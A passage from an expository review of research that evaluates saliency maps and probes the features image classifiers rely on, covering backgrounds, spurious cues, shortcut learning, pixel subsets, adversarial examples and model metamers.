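| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Signs changed almost at once, but the object stayed visible |
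| Guided backpropagation; guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

The mixed result for integrated gradients comes from its formula, which multiplies by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the model's weights are, so the digit always shows up. A person looking at the map could easily mistake the digit's appearance for an explanation.

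Layer-wise relevance propagation was not in the main comparison, but *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) tested it a year later. It reports that, with a VGG-16, the map still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of weights had been randomized.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95 percent of their training images. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit's strokes as evidence, even though the network had learned no connection between a digit's shape and its name.

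Passing the test shows little, since even a map of pure noise would pass if the noise depended on the weights. Failing it can also be hard to interpret. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, so even a faithful method would give similar maps for the two. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats such influences as confounders and constructs tasks to deal with them. On these tasks, guided backpropagation did as well as the ordinary gradient. The original result still shows that guided backpropagation reveals little about the InceptionV3 weights on ImageNet photographs, but it may not hold for every task.

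### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much accuracy falls, but the altered images are again unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent. The altered images therefore still held most of the information needed for the labels, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on images like them.

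Remove-and-retrain therefore alters both the training and test images and trains five new networks from scratch for each setting. A good map should lead to low accuracy, because the removed pixels are the ones that matter. The table gives the accuracy in percent on ImageNet. The Sobel filter is an edge detector. The last two methods compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the photograph, then average the squared gradients or take the gradients' variance.

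| Pixels ranked by | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Sobel filter | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.6 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 39.2 | 10.4 |

By this measure, three popular methods were worse than picking pixels at random. This was partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked large positive scores first, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as unimportant even if the network was very sensitive to it. When they squared the scores before ranking, which removes the sign, the three methods did slightly better than random choice but still much worse than SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. They could not fully explain why those two did so well.

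As with retraining after an ablation, the test now measures a different network from the one the map describes. If a map correctly highlights the fur that a classifier relies on, the new network can learn to use snouts instead and be just as accurate, so the correct map would look worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend removing different amounts of the image, so that accuracy drops visibly once a whole set of redundant cues is gone. They also argue that a large drop is good evidence for a map, because the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

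The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so scattered gaps destroy less information than one solid gap of the same total size. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when pixels were removed from CIFAR-10 images using integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, was among the best methods. Smoothing the maps was enough to bring the paper's own method up to Grad-CAM's level. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so part of the score must come from smoothness itself.

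A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly describes a "persistent blurriness bias" in remove-and-retrain and in ROAD, a related benchmark. A high ranking on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map identifies the right pixels.

### Birds with removable parts

Retraining would be unnecessary if the original network had already been trained on images of incomplete objects. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides such images using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, out of 2,592 possible combinations. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, for which the training target gives equal probability to every species that matches the remaining parts. Researchers can then delete a beak and measure the change in the class score without giving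 the network an unfamiliar kind of image.

To grade a heat map, they add up its scores within each part and compare the resulting order with the order of the actual losses. Over N test images, the correctness score is

$$\text{correctness}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

where ρ_n is the rank correlation between the two orders for image n. A map that always ranks the parts correctly scores 1, one that always reverses them scores 0, and one with no relation to the true order scores about 0.5.

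Two more scores cover other uses of a map. Completeness is high if keeping only the highlighted parts preserves the label and deleting them changes it. The score is lower if the map also highlights parts that don't matter. Contrastivity is high if, for two different species, each species' map highlights the parts that belong to it.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method on 500 images. All were weakest on correctness, and they tended to find the important areas but could not reliably rank them by importance. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients had the best average score, although it had done worse than random choice in the retraining test. Grad-CAM's maps tended to be incomplete, perhaps because they are coarse and the parts are small. Methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and their order changed from one network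 to another, so a ranking from one architecture may not hold for another.

BagNet got the highest overall score. This makes sense because a heat map can show its sum of separate patch scores without distortion, while no single score per part can fully describe how an ordinary network combines them. Measuring the loss from removing one part at a time has the same weakness. If two parts can replace each other, as in the max(a, b) example, both would seem unimportant, so some of the low correctness may come from the measurement itself. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified network in which each part acts separately.

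### What the scores cannot guarantee

Better engineering will not remove every limit of heat maps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods cannot, in general, be used to answer questions such as whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score.

The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others. The theorem also requires that the network come from a class rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks is, and that the baseline lie some distance from the image.

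One pixel is enough to see the main idea. Let its value be 1 and the baseline 0, and compare two possible networks:

$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=3x-4\max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the pixel's actual value, so completeness requires the pixel's score to be 1 for both. But near x = 1, brightening the pixel raises f and lowers g, because g climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls. Since the score is the same for both, we can't use it to tell f from g.

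Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart, and for groups of inputs as well as single ones. Suppose we try to detect networks that depend on a certain pixel, using only its attribution score. Let sensitivity be the chance of detecting a network that does depend on it, and specificity the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each in the worst case. Then

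$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect.

The worst case might be rare in networks that people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. On images, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a single pixel. The gradient and two other local methods, which the theorem does not cover, did no better. This is a harsh test for heat maps, because one pixel out of thousands barely affects the output and few people would read a map pixel by pixel. The results support the warning drawn from the theorem, but they are weaker evidence about whether a bright patch covering a whole ear is informative.

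The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and the gradient still correctly gives the effect of a sufficiently small change. Extra knowledge about how a network was trained could also rule out the problem cases. The most practical solution is to change the input and run the network again, as many times as the question requires. Lapuschkin's team did this when they cut out the source tag, and they based their conclusion on the edited pictures rather than on the map.

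*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated and several equally good models use them differently, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable across models and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, but the paper's worked cases are decision trees and linear regression, so it does not test how much the result matters in practice for convolutional networks.

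### An ear, or its fur?

A heat map can be correct in every sense discussed so far and still not show which feature the network used. If the map highlights a dog's ear, the network may have responded to the ear's pointed outline, its fur or its brown colour. All three occupy the same pixels, so three classifiers that each used a different one could produce the same map. The same ambiguity affects the disagreement over texture and shape. On a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a map that highlights the animal's body is consistent with the classifier using either the skin's texture or the cat's shape.

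More precise maps would not help, since even a map that marked the ear perfectly would include its colour, texture and shape. Researchers have to change one property and keep the others, for example by recolouring the ear, smoothing its fur or bending its outline, and see which change lowers the score. These edits can differ in strength and look unnatural, like the alterations that Burgert and colleagues applied to whole photographs.

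Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns relevance to the units of every layer on its way back to the pixels, so it can also identify a channel that contributed strongly to the "dog" score. Someone would then have to work out what that channel responds to, which is difficult for channels that respond to several things.

Some networks are designed to supply the missing description. ProtoPNet justifies a label by pairing patches of the photograph with similar-looking patches from the training images, called prototypes, so that a person can look for what the two have in common. Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 of these pairs on their synthetic birds. Only 510 had a body part in common, and 26 percent of the patches from the test images contained no part of the bird that could identify its species.

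## Do they decide on features people would not use or cannot see?

Shape, texture and part are words people use to describe objects, and researchers chose to test them before anyone knew what the networks had learned. Training reinforces the use of any property of a photograph that helps predict its label. That property could be something in the surroundings, like the source tag on the horse photographs, or a pattern too faint or scattered for a person to notice.

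### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much the background affects classification. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They used software to cut out each object and paste it onto the background of another photograph, from either the same class or a random one. Both versions contain the same kind of cutting errors, so the difference in accuracy between them shows the effect of the background. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s in percent. Guessing would give 11.

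| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Moving the object onto a new background of the right class lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy by 14 points, and using a random background instead lowered it by another 6. The cutting and pasting therefore probably did more damage than the misleading backgrounds. The network trained on nine classes depended on backgrounds more than twice as much. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained the difference, but neither had much effect.

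Even the background-only images contain some information about the object, because Xiao and colleagues covered it with a rectangle of repeated background whose size can indicate the object's size. A network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23 percent on such images, so scores slightly above chance are weak evidence that a network recognizes scenery.

For 87.5 percent of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier choose the background's class. This is a worst case, because they could pick the most misleading background for each object. They also report that networks trained on the nine-class photographs need the background for about 35 percent of images, meaning that the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the object stood on a random background. The new background may have caused some of these failures by misleading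 a network that could have managed without the old one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses black, white and noise backgrounds as controls, which suggest no particular class but are also unlike ordinary photographs.

More accurate networks tended to score higher on backgrounds alone and were also less easily misled by wrong ones. People also use context, especially when an object is blurred, so relying on it is not always a fault.

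### Bird feeders and graffiti

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for cues specific to individual classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, because the units of such networks are often easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units in the last layer before the classifier that contributed most to the class score. Online workers looked at photographs and heat maps for each unit and judged whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

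They judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, meaning that the units responded to something other than the main object. These units belonged to 93 of the 232 classes, and all five units for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" were spurious. The 232 classes included those on which networks did best and worst, so the proportion may differ for ImageNet as a whole.

Singla and Feizi added random noise to the regions that the units highlighted to test other networks. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4 percent of "drake" images correctly. Noise on a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a region of the duck itself lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects. But noise adds fine detail, which may disturb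 smooth water more than patterned feathers.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They call a spurious feature harmful if it triggers the class label in a photograph that doesn't contain the object. To find candidates, they multiplied each feature in the last layer by its weight for class k and looked for the main directions in which these products varied across the class's training images. The class score is then a sum of one contribution per direction, plus a constant:

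$$z_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

A researcher inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second person checked the results. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. One direction for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15 percent of the training photographs.

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of nine million photographs for images that showed only the spurious feature. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti without trains "freight car" and eucalyptus without animals "koala". They also labelled some photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. These photographs were unedited, so noise or rough edges from editing cannot explain the errors.

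For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 such photographs each. They then measured how often a network gives a genuine photograph of the class a higher probability for that class than it gives one of these. A ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet scored 0.803, so it ranked about one pair in five wrongly. A ConvNeXt first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which bird feeders and some other cues have their own classes, scored 0.910. These scores help compare networks but don't show how common the errors are, because a photograph was included only if at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled it.

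Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class scores. This raised the first ConvNeXt's score from 0.803 to 0.819 and left its ImageNet accuracy at 84.8 percent. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the score rose from 0.630 to 0.763 and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. So a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird" even though the classifier does not need it in most photographs, which also show the bird.

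### Why a network might learn the easier cue

A network may use a feeder to label an image as a hummingbird, even though the bird itself is a more reliable sign of the class. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image.

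Researchers trained ResNet-18s on artificial images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape indicating the class. When each colour was correct 90 percent of the time, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was larger but its colour was less reliable than the square's, the network still relied on the circle's colour more than a statistically optimal classifier would.

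Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with two layers. Let a_i be the scale of feature i in the input, which stands for its availability, and let μ_i be half the distance between its averages for the two classes, in standard deviations. Its predictivity is

$$\rho_i=\tfrac12\left[1+\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt2}\right)\right]$$

In an approximation of a ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

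$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

Suppose feature 1 has μ = 1 and is correct 84 percent of the time, while feature 2 has μ = 1.5 and is correct 93 percent of the time. If feature 1 has twice the scale, the two sides are 4 and 2.25, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature. A network without a nonlinear step does not have this bias. The theory gives little information about the size of the effect, because the researchers measured sensitivity by derivatives and the two features differ only from the ninth derivative onwards.

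In a more realistic test, Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s to tell water birds from land birds. The networks relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on water birds shown on land and land birds shown on water. This fits the cue-conflict results, in which networks classified images by texture less often when the texture covered only the object.

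Saying that a network uses a cue because it is available is circular if the only evidence of availability is that the network uses the cue. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by changing the size or colour of a cue and predicting the effect. Availability is still hard to separate from the cue's correlation with the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measure of availability rose when a shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

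### Pixels that mean little to people

Anyone can name a bird feeder. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for evidence that people could not name. They define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of pixels S for which

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

where x_S is the image with all other pixels masked, f_c is the network's probability for class c, and τ is a chosen threshold. For CIFAR-10, the algorithm repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the probability least. Carter and colleagues used the same procedure to keep the best 5 percent of each image, or about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18.

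| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete images | Complete images | 95.2 |
| Complete images | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8 |
| Complete images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1 |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0 |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3 |

Four people labelled 100 of the chosen subsets and were right 19 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for people on complete images.

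On ImageNet, an InceptionV3 needed an average of 9 percent of an image's pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the object, such as on the plate and table in a photograph of a pizza, or on bamboo in one of a giant panda. A new InceptionV3 trained on a chosen 10 percent of each image's pixels reached 71.4 percent top-1 accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 77.5 percent for an ordinary InceptionV3 on complete images.

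Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals shared by the training and test images. But the choice of which pixels to keep may itself reveal the label. The algorithm keeps the pixels that support the first network's prediction, which is usually correct. If it tended to keep pixels near the top for aeroplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the classes from the pixels' positions and ignore their colours. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much they reveal.

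Random pixels are a useful comparison because their positions contain no information about the image. On CIFAR-10, classifiers retrained on random pixels reached 51 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for chosen pixels. The gap may be much smaller on ImageNet, since a ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reached 63.5 percent. Much of the InceptionV3's success may therefore come from information spread throughout the photograph.

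The chosen subsets also work poorly for other networks trained on complete images. A ResNet-18 labelled its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 that differed only in its random start reached only 25.8 percent on them. The subsets therefore depend partly on the individual network, and they also depend on the search algorithm. Two versions of the search tended to select different areas of CIFAR-10 images, and one cluster along the bottom edge came from how the algorithm broke ties.

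Even if a pattern predicts the class, the network may use a different one. Reimers, Runge and Denzler demonstrated this in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* with noisy pictures of a box and a cross. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, but their network had a single filter and could detect only one of them. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the network's output. When the researchers compared pictures within each class, only the pattern the filter detected still varied with the output.

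Reimers and colleagues applied the same test to skin lesions, whose symmetry is hard to edit without changing their area or border. They conclude that a classifier used symmetry to identify seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not melanoma. Other properties may vary with symmetry even within a class, so the test is more convincing when researchers can rule them out.

### Several sufficient regions

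*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each ImageNet photograph into a 7×7 grid and searched for minimal groups of squares that kept a VGG network's confidence at 90 percent or more of its original level. Ten squares, about a fifth of the area, were enough in about 80 percent of the photographs.

The paper's widest search found an average of 1.9 sufficient regions per photograph when regions could not share any squares, and 4.5 when any two could share one. The paper's breakdown is lower, with a single separate region for 79 percent of photographs and more than one for about 18 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. The search did not try every combination, so it may have missed some regions.

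As with the fur-or-snout classifier, no single feature is decisive when a photograph has several separate regions that are each sufficient for the label, because the label can stay the same when any one of them is removed. A list of these regions describes such a case better than a single ranking of pixels. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly covered images would reduce the network's confidence less. Students who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions got 8.6 of 10 questions right, while those who saw ordinary heat maps got about 5.4, barely better than guessing.

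### Predictive patterns that are easy to destroy

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network mislabel it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these changes work because networks use non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in real photographs but that a small change can reverse.

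An invented example shows how a pattern can predict the label reliably yet be easy to reverse. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and cat photographs have a fixed pattern in which each of 10,000 pixels is 0.01 brighter or darker than average. Dog photographs have the opposite pattern. Each pixel also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.25, which hides the pattern from a person. A network can multiply each pixel by +1 or −1 to match the cat pattern and average the results. If the pixels vary independently, the standard deviation of that average is only 0.25/√10,000 = 0.0025, a quarter of the 0.01 the pattern contributes, so the network is almost always right. Yet changing each pixel by 0.02 can turn the cat pattern into the dog pattern.

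Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that a trained network gave each one a new label, for example "cat" for a dog. They then trained a new network only on the altered photographs, using the new labels as the correct ones. To a person, almost all of these labels were wrong. The new network still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs well above chance, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real cats and dogs.

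Published replies disputed how far this result extends. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and did not help a new network trained on them to classify real photographs. Some adversarial examples may therefore exploit faults specific to one network. Eric Wallace argued in the same discussion that the training experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors. A network's wrong labels can carry information about what it has learned, so a new network trained on those labels can partly copy the first.

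Ang Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that non-robust features are useful for training with labels but much less useful for methods that learn from images without labels. This weakens the claim that non-robust features are features in the same sense as fur or wheels, but classifiers trained with labels may still use them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause for adversarial examples. If features share units, as when a dog and a bird together activated the "car" signal in the earlier example, small changes to several features can add up to a false signal for another. The weakness would then come from how the network stores features, even if people would recognize each one.

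Experiments suggest that people can sometimes detect part of what misleads a network. In experiments cited in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), participants saw adversarial images and guessed which label a machine would choose. They did well above chance for most images, although choosing between offered labels is easier than naming an image unaided.

### Images that are the same only to the network

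Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a given system treats as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for trained networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until its activations in one layer matched those of a natural image x. In simplified form, the search minimizes

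$$\lVert h_l(x')-h_l(x)\rVert^2$$

where h_l is the list of activations in layer l and x′ is the new image. If the match is exact, every later layer also gives the same activations and the network assigns the same label. People then tried to recognize the results.

People could usually recognize metamers matched at early layers, but their recognition declined with depth and fell close to chance for the last layers of standard networks. Some decline is unavoidable, because a ResNet-50, for example, reduces about 150,000 input numbers to 2,048 before its final layer, so very different images can produce the same activations. But if the network discarded only differences that people also ignore when they recognize objects, people would still recognize the object in its metamers.

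Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognize, though not as easy as natural images. Feather and colleagues also found that networks often failed to recognize each other's metamers. Much of what a network treats as equivalent is therefore specific to that network. Carter's pixel subsets also transferred poorly between networks. *MAME*, a later paper, uses human feedback to guide the search for metamers.

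A metamer shows which image differences leave a layer's activations unchanged, but not which feature decided the natural photograph's label. It may also produce the same activations as the photograph through different processing in the earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues found for images that strongly activate the last layer.

### A real signal or a quirk?

Networks may detect real regularities that people have no words for, or they may exploit accidents of data collection. Accuracy on a standard test set cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. If the photographs of one class came from a camera that leaves a faint pattern, the pattern would predict that class equally well in both sets. Carter and colleagues cite a medical classifier that relied on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they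 already suspected. The rulers helped predict the label in that collection, but they would mislead the classifier in a clinic where doctors measured every lesion.

Feeders are a real signal in this limited sense, because they attract hummingbirds and the cue works in other photographs. The evidence for faint patterns is weaker. The training experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that some of the patterns adversarial changes exploit help classify real test images. The failures of pixel subsets and metamers to transfer to other networks suggest that some patterns may be peculiar to one trained network and don't reflect regularities in the world or in the image collection. Testing on photographs from new sources could separate regularities in the world from those in one collection, and comparing networks trained from different random starts could identify patterns peculiar to one network.

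Such faint patterns also make the earlier results on texture and shape harder to interpret, because shuffling, blurring and smoothing can destroy them along with the cues that researchers meant to remove. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing features that are neither texture nor shape. But the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away fine detail, so it did not need the finest patterns for most of those photographs. Broader faint patterns might have survived the smoothing, and the experiment cannot show whether the network used them.
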